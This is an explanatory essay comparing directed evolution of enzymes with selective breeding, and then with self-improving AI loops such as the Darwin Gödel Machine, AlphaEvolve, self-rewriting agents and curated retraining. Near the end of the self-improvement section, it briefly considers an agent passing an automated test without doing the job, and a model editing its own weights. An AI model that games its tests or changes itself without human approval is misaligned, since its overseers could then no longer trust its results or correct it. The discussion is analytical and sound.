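One of Arnold's early successes was with subtilisin E, a bacterial enzyme that cuts up other proteins. Chemists wanted to use it in organic solvents, where it can also run in reverse and join amino acids together, but the natural enzyme loses most of its activity in one such solvent, dimethylformamide (DMF). In *Tuning the activity of an enzyme for unusual environments*, Chen and Arnold (1993) set out to restore that activity.

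Chen and Arnold began with a version of the enzyme that already combined four useful changes, each found separately. They mutated most of its gene with error-prone PCR and grew bacterial colonies on plates containing casein, a milk protein. Working enzyme digests the casein and leaves a clear halo around the colony. Because DMF would have harmed the bacteria, they used a filter to transfer the secreted enzyme to a second plate containing 35% DMF. The colony with the largest halo supplied the next parent. They did this three times and screened about 4,000 colonies in all.

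The final enzyme had six further amino acid changes. In 60% DMF it was 256 times as efficient as the natural enzyme, and still about a third as efficient as the natural enzyme is in water. The 256-fold gain includes the effect of the four initial changes, though it is sometimes attributed to the three rounds alone. In 40% DMF, the starting version was already about 47 times as efficient as the natural enzyme, and the three rounds multiplied this by about three.

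The method for generating mutations used no information about solvents, but it was biased. Chen and Arnold's mixture of DNA building blocks produced mostly transitions, the class of DNA change that Stoltzfus and McCandlish found over-represented in repeated adaptations. The search could therefore reach only some of the 19 possible amino acid replacements at each position. It still succeeded because useful changes were common enough that a few thousand colonies had yielded between six and nine of them. Arnold recalled that her group could not have planned the changes and could not explain afterwards how they worked. This is fairly strong evidence that the researchers contributed by testing and accumulating changes rather than inventing them.

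### You get what you screen for

Arnold started from what she called the fundamental rule of the field, "You get what you screen for." The rule is partly a warning, since a screen selects for whatever raises the measurement, whether or not it is what the researcher wanted. She told Science Friday that what you searched for may not be what you want.

In the subtilisin experiment, one use Chen and Arnold had in mind was synthesis, but their screen measured digestion, the reverse reaction. They tested three enzymes at making a chain of the amino acid methionine in 70% DMF. The natural enzyme made no detectable product. An earlier version, with three changes, made about 15 milligrams. The final version was about three times as efficient as that ancestor at cutting a test peptide in 40% DMF, but it also made about 15 milligrams. Digestion had been a good proxy for synthesis over the first large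 gain, but the later improvement in digestion brought no visible improvement in synthesis. One comparison of yields after a day or two doesn't prove that synthesis had stopped improving along with digestion, because something other than the enzyme's speed may have limited the reaction.

Stability shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Nobody had screened for enzymes that last nearly three weeks. After 460 hours in 70% DMF, the ancestor with three changes kept 63% of its activity, the natural enzyme 49%, and the final version 43%.

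The screen also selected changes whose value is unclear. Four amino acid changes appeared together in the first round, but only one clearly raised the enzyme's efficiency when Chen and Arnold tested it alone. The other three may help at higher concentrations of DMF, or may have enlarged the halo by making the enzyme slightly more stable. They may also have had no effect on the halo and been selected only because they were in the same gene as the change that enlarged it.

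Researchers can correct a criterion once they notice the gap. In *Directed evolution of subtilisin E in Bacillus subtilis to enhance total activity*, You and Arnold took the ten-change enzyme through two more generations, this time aiming for total activity, which depends on both how much enzyme the cells produce and how good each molecule is.

The maxim also explains why Arnold accepted screens of a few thousand variants and rejected the growth or survival selections that microbiologists favoured, which can search millions in one experiment. Bacterial survival could not measure the properties she cared about, such as whether a protein worked in an unusual solvent or made one specific product.

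### An enzyme for carbon–silicon bonds

No known organism makes bonds between carbon and silicon, although chemists do so routinely. In *Directed Evolution of Cytochrome c for Carbon–Silicon Bond Formation*, Kan, Lewis and colleagues (2016) looked for a protein that could be evolved to make them.

Kan and colleagues tested proteins that contain heme, the iron compound that gives blood its colour. They counted turnovers, the number of product molecules made per molecule of catalyst, and measured how strongly each protein favoured one of the product's two mirror-image forms, a difference that often matters in drugs. In their supplementary results, cytochrome c from cow hearts reached 54 turnovers but made the two forms in nearly equal amounts. Cytochrome c from *Rhodothermus marinus*, a bacterium from submarine hot springs in Iceland, reached only 34, but over 98% of its product was one form.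 They chose the bacterial protein, giving up some activity at the start because they expected to be able to breed for it later. In the bacterium, this protein carries electrons and has no known role as a catalyst.

The researchers chose which positions to mutate instead of mutating the protein at random. Its crystal structure showed that the amino acid at position 100 was attached to the iron, and they reasoned that it would have to move out of the way for the reaction to happen. So they made and tested a library with every possible amino acid at that position, then did the same in turn at two other positions close to the iron.

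| Version | Turnovers | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Natural protein | 44 | |
| Position 100 changed | 549 | 12.5-fold |
| Position 75 also changed | 892 | 1.6-fold |
| Position 103 also changed | 1,518 | 1.7-fold |

Each library had at most twenty different proteins, which the researchers encoded in 22 DNA versions. Ninety randomly picked colonies have a (21/22)⁹⁰, or about 1.5%, chance of missing any particular version, so one 96-well plate nearly covers a library. The overall gain was about 34-fold, though the starting value was imprecise (44 ± 27). The better-known "more than 15-fold" improvement is relative to the best synthetic catalysts for this kind of reaction, not the starting enzyme.

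The order of the rounds probably mattered. The change at position 103 gave no improvement when added to the version with only position 100 changed (520 turnovers, down from 549), but it raised turnovers from 892 to 1,518 when added after the change at position 75. If the team had searched position 103 second, they would probably have passed over this change.

Kan and colleagues' protein also improved in a way they had not screened for. With a molecule that could react at either a nitrogen or a silicon atom, the natural protein catalysed the reaction at nitrogen slightly more often. Each round of evolution shifted the balance towards silicon, until 97% of the product had the carbon–silicon bond. Darwin would have called this correlation of growth, in which selection for one trait also changes others.

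### Evolution without anyone picking survivors

In 2011 Kevin Esvelt, Jacob Carlson and David Liu introduced phage-assisted continuous evolution, in which nobody measures individual variants or decides which to keep. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria, and the M13 phage needs a gene called gene III to produce infectious offspring. As *Directed Evolution Methods for Enzyme Engineering* describes, the phage carries the gene researchers want to evolve, and the bacterium it infects switches on gene III only if the evolving protein performs the desired function. Extra DNA in the bacteria makes the phage mutate as it multiplies.

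The phages live in a vessel called a lagoon. Fresh bacteria flow in and used ones flow out, so phages that reproduce too slowly wash away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one lagoon volume flows through every hour. If the contents mix well, about 37% of the phages present at the start of an hour will still be there at the end. After washout, a lineage that triples every hour grows by about 10% an hour, while one that only doubles shrinks by about 26%. Starting from equal numbers, the first outnumbers the second by about 17,000 to one after a day. *Integrating Computational Design and Experimental Approaches for Next-Generation Biologics* reports that the method completes hundreds of rounds in days or weeks.

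The researchers' work is to link a protein's function to its reproduction. *Phage-assisted evolution and protein engineering yield compact, efficient prime editors* reports an elaborate example. A prime editor is a protein machine that rewrites short stretches of DNA. The researchers took gene III, which the phage needs to reproduce, out of the phage and put it in the bacteria, with a switch that only the enzyme T7 RNA polymerase can turn on. Then they broke the gene for that enzyme by deleting one DNA letter. A phage could reproduce only if its editor put the letter back.

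In the first version of the system, the researchers also placed just one part of the editor on the phage and left the part that cuts DNA in the bacteria, so only the part on the phage could evolve. Once they had decided what would count as success and which part could change, they did not need to examine individual phages.

Continuous evolution falls between breeding and natural selection. People set the criterion, as pigeon breeders do, but nobody picks the survivors, just as nobody picks them among Darwin's wolves. The method also blurs Darwin's distinction between selection for people's benefit and selection for the creature's own, because researchers create conditions in which editing DNA benefits the phage. By contrast, a pigeon fancier who helps a short-beaked chick out of its egg protects the bird from the consequences of a trait the fancier prefers.

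Spiegelman's RNA experiments are closer to natural selection. According to *Protein engineering*, a status report from 2026, viral RNA that he repeatedly transferred to fresh tubes soon became shorter and multiplied 15 times faster than its ancestor. Unlike the evolving gene in a phage, this RNA didn't have to do anything except get copied.

Proxies remain a problem even when people do not do the selecting. A phage benefits from anything that switches on gene III, so a mutation that did this without improving the protein would also spread. Researchers also disagree to some extent about whether laboratory screens or selection in living cells better test for the desired property. *Potential for Applying Continuous Directed Evolution to Plant Enzymes* argues that testing enzymes inside living cells avoids the artefacts of laboratory screens, which may resemble real conditions poorly. Arnold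 had rejected growth and survival selections for nearly the opposite reason. Both positions can be right, since a plant enzyme has to work in a cell and her subtilisin had to work in a solvent that damages cells.

### Models that propose the variants

The carbon–silicon enzyme shows why researchers might want help from a model. The value of a change at position 103 depended on the amino acid at position 75, an interaction called epistasis. With five interacting positions there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million combinations, too many to screen in plates. Changing one position at a time can miss the best of them.

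*Active learning-assisted directed evolution* (2025) tackled a problem of this size. The task was to improve five interacting positions in an enzyme for a reaction, unknown in nature, that forms a three-carbon ring. In active learning, researchers measure a batch of variants and use the results to train a model that predicts how well untested combinations will do and how uncertain each prediction is. The next batch can include both promising variants and ones whose results would improve the model. The new measurements are then added to the training data.

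Three rounds in the laboratory raised the yield of the desired product from 12% to 93%. The gain is only about eightfold, but a yield can't exceed 100%, so little further improvement was possible. Even a thousand tests per round would have covered less than 0.1% of the combinations. The laboratory result shows that the method can solve a hard case, but the argument that it can outperform ordinary directed evolution also relies on simulations with existing data.

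Testing only the mutants with the highest predicted activity can leave a model short of useful variation, much like a breeder's closed flock. *Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE* (2025) reports that the results of such a round are too alike to train a good model for the next. Its remedy relies mainly on a protein language model, which learns from many protein sequences which ones look natural. In simulations on 20 proteins, the method found 23% more of the top tenth of mutants than the best competing method. An extra step to vary each batch had little effect in these tests, so the simulations are stronger evidence for using prior information than for adding variety for its own sake.

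Other models are used to design the library before any rounds begin. *Machine learning-guided co-optimization of fitness and diversity facilitates combinatorial library design* (2024) started from the natural form of the cytochrome c that Kan and colleagues had used. The aim was a library containing catalysts for both carbon–silicon and carbon–boron bonds, each of which had previously taken a separate three-round campaign. The library produced new catalysts with high activity.

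In automated laboratories, machines also build and test the variants. *High-throughput yeast engineering in biofoundries*, a review from January 2026, describes systems, guided by protein language models, that generated enzyme variants, built and tested them, and refined the designs over several rounds. According to the review, early platforms of this kind have succeeded at narrow tasks such as optimising an enzyme, and engineering whole cells is the next step.

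*Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, a review from July 2026, describes a stronger example. In a laboratory that Zhang and colleagues built, AI agents based on large language models turned written instructions into protocols, checked the instruments and ran them. Their task was to improve a DNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA, for use in a sequencing machine. After three autonomous rounds, the best variant had a sequencing error rate 37% lower than that of a commercial enzyme. The commercial enzyme is a demanding baseline, but this comparison doesn't measure how much the variant improved on its own parent.

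The proportion of tested variants that counted as hits rose from about 60% in the first round to 65% and then 70%. The review suggests that the system may help with the diminishing returns usual in directed evolution, though three figures from one enzyme are weak evidence for a trend. The high hit rate is more striking than its rise, since Romero and Arnold put the share of random changes that help at 1% or less. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a hit need not be an improvement on the parent, but a generator that produces hits more than half the time is clearly not making changes at random.

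The amount of human involvement differs a good deal between these experiments, although people chose the goal in all of them.

| Experiment | Source of the variants | What people decided | How the next parents emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtilisin E | Random copying errors | The parent, the solvent and the halo test | Researchers took the colony with the largest halo |
| Cytochrome c | Every amino acid at selected positions | The reaction, the parent, the positions and their order | Researchers took the best performer |
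| Prime editor in phage | Mutation as the phage multiplied | Which part could evolve, and which repair would let a phage reproduce | Faster-reproducing phages displaced the others |
| Active learning | Combinations that a model ranked | The enzyme, the five positions and the product to maximise | A model trained on the measurements guided the next batch |
| Agent-run laboratory | Designs from the automated system | The enzyme, its use and the written instructions | The system ran three rounds by itself |

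In the last two rows, the generator deserves more credit for supplying the parts than random mutation did. Some of that credit belongs to natural selection, though, because a protein language model learns what looks natural from the sequences of living things, which natural selection kept. Arnold's laboratory also started from the results of that earlier selection, but as a parent gene rather than as training data.

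## AI agents that rewrite themselves under a human-written test

The agent-run laboratory was improving an enzyme, but some AI systems apply the same method to themselves, so the program writing the variants is also what people want to improve. Several of these systems build on the *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent repeatedly edit its own code, and compared the resulting versions on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.

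The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic programs, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. "Darwin" refers to the growing population of agents that they keep and breed from.

A coding agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, which contains the model's written instructions, the tools it can use and the order in which it works. Zhang and colleagues froze the model's learned parameters and let only the software evolve. They deliberately made the first agent simple, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The editing tool could only show or overwrite a whole file at a time.

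### One iteration, step by step

A run lasts 80 iterations, each of which produces one new agent. The archive begins with the first agent, adds each later working agent and its test score, and never removes any.

To choose a parent, the software draws from the archive at random, with odds that depend on two numbers. One is α, the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solved. The other is n, the number of working children it already has. An agent's weight in the draw is

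1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. A childless agent that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047, so the software draws the better agent about ten times as often. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, almost the same as the weaker agent's. Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave neglected lineages another chance, whereas a pigeon fancier would probably breed from a champion as often as possible.

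OpenAI's o1, a second frozen model, then diagnoses the parent's failure. It receives the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed and the official tests for that task. It proposes one improvement, written like a request that a user might file with a software project. The human-written prompt requires changes that would help on any project and forbids some practices, such as loops that might never end. Zhang and colleagues' appendix shows that o1 analysed the logs, although their main text describes the parent as analysing its own. They see no fundamental reason why an agent could not do this alone.

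The parent then carries out the request on its own code. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the edits, using the tools and routines the parent has inherited. An improvement can therefore feed back into the process, because a parent with a better editing tool may write better children.

The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, the more expensive of the two benchmarks, an agent that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140. Any child that runs and can still edit a codebase joins the archive, however low its score. In the SWE-bench run, 41 of 80 new agents (51.3%) qualified. Admission is therefore a test of viability, and selection for breeding happens later, when the software draws the next parent.

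| Step | People | Frozen language model | Evolved agent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Wrote the software, which agents cannot edit | No part | No part |
| Choice of parent | Wrote the formula | No part | No part, though its score affects the odds |
| Diagnosis | Wrote the prompt | o1 proposes the change | No part, though o1 reads it |
| Rewriting | No part | Claude writes the edits | Supplies the tools and routines |
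| Test | Chose the tasks and the tests | Solves the tasks | Supplies the tools and routines |
| Admission | Wrote the rule | No part | Must still be able to edit code |

### Gains, transfer and cost

One edit in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent made it check its answers before submitting them. If an answer was empty or changed only test files, the agent tried again, making at most three attempts. Other edits let it view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage, or produce several solutions and have a model pick the best. These are sensible changes that a human engineer might have made.

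SWE-bench Verified, the version Zhang and colleagues used, gives an agent real bug reports from open-source projects and checks its fixes with the projects' own tests. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, close to the 51.0% that the best checked open-source agent designed by people solved on the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some shortfall is normal when one picks the best of many agents on a small test, because the top score is usually partly due to luck.

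The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original agent. This is good evidence that the evolved software was useful apart from the model it evolved with. But the agent that had evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs of generality, but a gain of 1.2 points is weak evidence of it.

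These scores are now out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI models went from low single digits to saturating SWE-bench within two years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the test "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, in which OpenAI found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The gain from 20% to 50% remains a fair before-and-after comparison, since the model and the test stayed the same. But a test that rejects correct work would have lowered some good agents' odds of becoming parents.

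One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so if all 41 working agents took all 60 tasks, testing them cost about $14,000. Testing the variants probably cost much more than writing them.

### What the two ablations isolate

Zhang and colleagues report two main ablations, which are repeats of an experiment with one part removed. In a third, the software always makes new agents from the best one so far.

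| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always breed from the best | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The first ablation tests the effect of self-improvement in the strict sense by having the original agent make all the changes. The agents still vary and the test still compares them, but better descendants never write code for the next generation. The score still rose by 19 points, and letting the improved agents do the rewriting added another 11. It also seems to have reduced the number of broken agents, since only 32.5% of the new agents worked when the original agent wrote every edit. The evidence on Polyglot is weaker, because a 10-point gap there is five tasks out of 50. The full system also cost over twice as much to run on SWE-bench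 as either main ablation, so some of its advantage may come from the extra spending.

The second ablation removes selection by benchmark score as well as the archive, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a test of the archive. Each working child replaces its parent even if it scores worse, which is close to breeding pigeons from whichever chick hatched last. Without selection by score, the edits gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, even though a capable model aimed each one at an observed failure.

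Always choosing the best agent as the parent restores selection and recovers about 17 of the 27 points lost. The other 10 seem to come from keeping weaker lineages in the archive. Twice in the ancestry of the final SWE-bench agent, a child scored lower than its parent but had descendants that beat every earlier agent. The archive thus lets the software leave the minor peaks in Romero and Arnold's landscape by passing through lower-scoring agents.

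### AlphaEvolve and the models behind it

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which the company's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better programs go into the prompts for the next proposals. The evolving programs do jobs such as multiplying matrices or scheduling work in a data centre. AlphaEvolve does not rewrite itself, but some of the programs it improved help to train Gemini.

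*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that people give AlphaEvolve its instructions, first program and evaluator. Only correct, high-ranking programs return to the database, which is a stricter admission rule than the Darwin Gödel Machine's. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the model the generator and the evaluator the "fitness function", so different components generate and evaluate the programs.

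Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on over 50 open mathematical problems and reported that most of the experiments could be set up within hours. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of the problems and improved on it in 20%. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical research, describes more human work than the short setup time suggests, with experts spending many months finding hidden constraints and working out what to reward. Both accounts can be right, because someone can write a first evaluator in an afternoon and discover only after seeing the results that it rewards the wrong thing.

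AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models it runs on, by 1%. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications, which take up much of a language model's training, into smaller ones. This made one matrix multiplication routine 23% faster. That speed-up means the routine took about 19% less time, so it must have accounted for roughly a twentieth of training time. Google DeepMind reported a speed-up of up to 32.5% for another routine, FlashAttention. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

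These are the company's own figures, and the first is the most relevant to self-improvement. Gemini helped cut Gemini's training time by 1%, but faster training doesn't in itself make a model better at proposing programs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the agent uses an improved editing tool to make the next edit.

AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. The chip's designers checked that the change was correct before it went into a chip design, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. AlphaEvolve used automatic scores to select programs, but people still helped decide which results were used.

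### The newest self-rewriting agents

A later experiment shows how much the diagnosis prompt contributed to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tried the system on two tasks outside programming: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot. With its original prompt, the system scored a median of 0.0 on both. After people rewrote the prompt for each task, it scored 0.590 and 0.348. In this case a few paragraphs of human instruction made a large difference, although the starting agent failed at the first task partly because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

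A hyperagent can rewrite the part of itself that decides what to change. It scored 0.710 and 0.372 without a custom prompt, but its advantage over the custom prompts was not statistically significant. In the main experiments, people set the tasks, the tests and the rule for choosing parents, and the language model did not change.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed the benchmark from the self-improvement loop in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. In each generation of their system, ELITE, the model looks for weaknesses in the agent's code and tries several improvements, each on a separate copy of the same parent. It then reads all the copies, identifies which changes are compatible and writes a single descendant that combines them. Automatic checks test whether the descendant runs, and if it fails, the system keeps the parent.

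On 60 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the agent's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants, reached 88.3%. Each task is worth 1.7 points, so the gap between ELITE and the Darwin Gödel Machine was less than one task. ELITE took about a ninth of the time. When Ren and colleagues removed the program's checks, performance collapsed.

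In the no-archive ablation, too, the score did not affect which agents reproduced, and SWE-bench performance rose by only three points. The comparison is loose because the methods and benchmarks differ, but it suggests that a generator able to judge and combine its own edits depends much less on a selector. ELITE is also a borderline case of human-curated self-improvement, because people wrote the instructions for judging the changes, such as checking whether two of them conflict, but the model did the judging. People then used a benchmark to test whether this had worked.

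Other successors each change one step of the earlier system. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares agents across the archive before writing an edit, whereas the earlier system looked at one agent's failure on one task. To reduce the cost of testing, *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) has a language model compare and rank the candidate edits, according to Ren and colleagues, which moves part of the selector's work to a model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, groups these ideas with Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen and colleagues (2026) conclude that such systems can keep useful changes and sometimes improve how they make later ones, but that nobody has yet shown reliably accelerating improvement.

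None of these agents change the language model itself. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own parameters and to graded answers to practice math problems. The model could edit the parameters, run itself to test an edit, and then submit or withdraw it. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model submitted three edits and withdrew five in eight sessions, and the best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen.

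Each of the eight sessions began from the original parameters, so the gains did not build on one another, although the abstract describes accuracy as only rising over the sessions. By Lewontin's conditions, this process has variation and selection but lacks inheritance, so it resembles picking the best of several attempts more than breeding. The paper is a preprint about one family of models, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. Liu and colleagues ask that a person approve every model that makes itself.

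MiniMax has described a similar arrangement in commercial work. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* covers an experiment in which M2.7 spent over 100 rounds improving another model's programming performance. M2.7 studied failures, changed code, ran tests, and kept or discarded each change. MiniMax claims a 30% improvement on its own internal tests, which outsiders cannot check.

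### Anthropic's account of its own work

At Anthropic, the variants are proposed changes to its code, and a change survives if it is merged into the shared codebase, where later work builds on it. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers set the goals, direct the work and review it. An automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past code and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

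The company says that human review has become a bottleneck. This affects who gets credit, because reviewers who cannot read everything must either slow the work down or let software accept more of it.

Claude does best when someone else has fixed the goal. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude must make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-times figure alone.

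In a more open project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered between the weak supervisor working alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

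Anthropic has also looked at whether Claude could take over more of the decisions about research direction. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, and asked models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A Claude model judged the comparisons, and Anthropic has an interest in the result, but even on this evidence, people at their best still choose directions better than the models do.

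| Case | Who sets the goal | Who writes the variants | Who accepts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | People, through the evaluator | Gemini models | The evaluator, with human checks before some uses |
| Hyperagents | People, through the tasks | A frozen model using code that earlier variants rewrote | Software, under rules people wrote |
| ELITE | People, through written instructions | A frozen model using the agent's own code | The model, if the program passes basic checks |
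| Weight-rewriting model | People, through graded problems | The model | The model |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Researchers | The model | The model, with researchers stepping in on critical decisions |
| Anthropic's codebase | Staff | Mostly Claude | An automated reviewer and engineers |

### A breeder's standard without the breeder

Most of these loops resemble methodical selection, because people set a standard before the run begins and the software then selects towards it. The sheep breeders of Saxony graded their merinos three times because a single inspection is unreliable, and the Darwin Gödel Machine may test its most promising agents in three stages for the same reason.

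The breeders of Saxony looked at their sheep, so a man grading wool could also notice that an animal was lame, or change his mind about what makes a good fleece. An automatic test applies a person's standard without that person looking at the result. SWE-bench, for example, gives a tidy repair and a clumsy one the same credit if both pass. Somebody once took a liking to something new in the fantail's ancestor, but under an automatic test, an odd feature in a coding agent spreads only if it happens to raise the score or is inherited along with something that does.

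In these projects, people check the work before and after a run. Zhang and colleagues read through logs and edits to see whether any agent had memorised answers, and found none that had. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve came closer to what a breeder does, since they studied the results and then changed what they asked for. During a run, however, only the test determines which agents are kept, so an agent that found a way to pass it without doing the job would keep producing descendants until someone looked.

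## Retraining models on the outputs people prefer

Midjourney, a service that makes pictures from written descriptions, answers each request with four images, and the user can pick one to get at a higher resolution. The JourneyDB dataset collects the images that users picked, and developers can train new image models on it. These users look at the candidates, as the Saxon breeders looked at their sheep, but most presumably just want a picture and aren't thinking about future models.

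In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues worked out what happens when such a loop runs for many rounds. Each round has three steps.

1. The current model produces K candidates. For Midjourney, K is four.
2. A person picks one. Every possible output x has a preference score r(x) and a weight exp(r(x)), and the chance of picking a candidate is proportional to its weight.
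3. Developers train the next model on the picked outputs, either alone or mixed with original data.

### The equation and an example

Let p_t(x) be the share of the model's outputs in round t that are x. If people choose from very many candidates and developers train only on their picks, the next model's shares are

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · exp(r(x)) / (average weight of the current outputs).

Dividing by the average only makes the shares add up to 100%, so we can shorten this to p_{t+1}(x) ∝ p_t(x) · exp(r(x)).

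Biologists use the same equation for a population whose members reproduce by copying themselves. A type's share of the next generation is its current share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness. In curated retraining, the types are outputs, and each output's weight takes the place of fitness.

Suppose that a model produces only two outputs, A with weight 2 and B with weight 1, and that A starts at 10%. After one round, A's share is

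(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.2 / 1.1 ≈ 18%.

The odds of A against B double every round. They start at 1 to 9 and reach 32 to 9 after five rounds, when A makes up about 78% of the outputs. After ten rounds, A makes up 99%.

If A starts at zero, it stays at zero, because doubling zero gives zero. However long the loop runs, the model will only produce things that the first model could already produce. Neander's argument that selection helps to create new combinations relied on new mutations arising among the survivors of earlier rounds, and this equation has no such step. A real neural network is less limited, since it can combine features of its training examples in new ways, but that variation comes from the network, not from people's preferences.

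The equation also assumes that the next model exactly reproduces the mix of picked outputs and that the scores never change. With few candidates, the change is slower, because an output's share can grow at most K-fold in a round. In the example, A would reach 13% after one round with two candidates and 15% with four.

### Higher scores and less variety

The equation also gives the size of the improvement. After one round, the average weight rises by the variance of the weights divided by their average. In the example, the average starts at 1.1 and the variance at 0.09, so the average rises by 0.09 / 1.1 ≈ 0.08, to about 1.18. If all outputs had the same weight, the variance would be zero and choosing among them would not raise the average.

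Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result for any K of at least two. They assume that the scores have a ceiling and that the first model sometimes produces outputs close to it. The average weight then rises towards the maximum, while the variance falls to zero. If the first model gives the best outputs a positive probability, only those outputs remain in the end, in their original proportions. The loop therefore stalls because selection uses up the variation it depends on, as in the breeding experiments that de Vries and Morgan cited.

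They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, using an image classifier in place of people. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and the procedure kept 2,500 of them based on a score from the classifier. When the score was the estimated probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to producing aeroplanes. In a second test, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This score was not designed to favour any class, but some classes still grew at the expense of others, probably because the classifier was surer about some kinds of picture. Selective breeding has similar side effects, when selecting for one trait also changes others.

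Mixing in original data limits the collapse. If half of every training set in the example is original data, in which A makes up 10%, A's share stops growing at 25%. People's picks are then 40% A, and averaging that with the 10% in the original data gives 25% again. The original data also protect against permanent loss, because they bring A back even if the current model has stopped producing it, much as a breeder might keep some birds of the old stock to recover a lost trait.

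This protection makes the improvement smaller. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with original data in the mix, the average weight still ends up above its starting value, though not necessarily at the maximum. They also bound how far the model moves from the original data, provided that the picked outputs make up less than 1/K of each training set. In a CIFAR-10 test designed to illustrate these results, with one-third picked images, the classes stayed roughly even while the average score rose and then levelled off.

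### When the people choosing disagree

Everyone in the example agreed that A was better. Real users disagree, and this sometimes preserves variety.

In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) modelled raters who disagree randomly around a shared score, and the outputs with the highest average weight still took over. Without original data, the result was also very sensitive to small changes in the scores. If A and B start with equal shares and equal weights, each stays at 50%. If A's weight is 1% higher, A outnumbers B by 100 to 1 after about 460 rounds. They can guarantee stability when original data make up more than (K − 1)/K of each training set, which is three-quarters when K is four, though less may be enough in practice.

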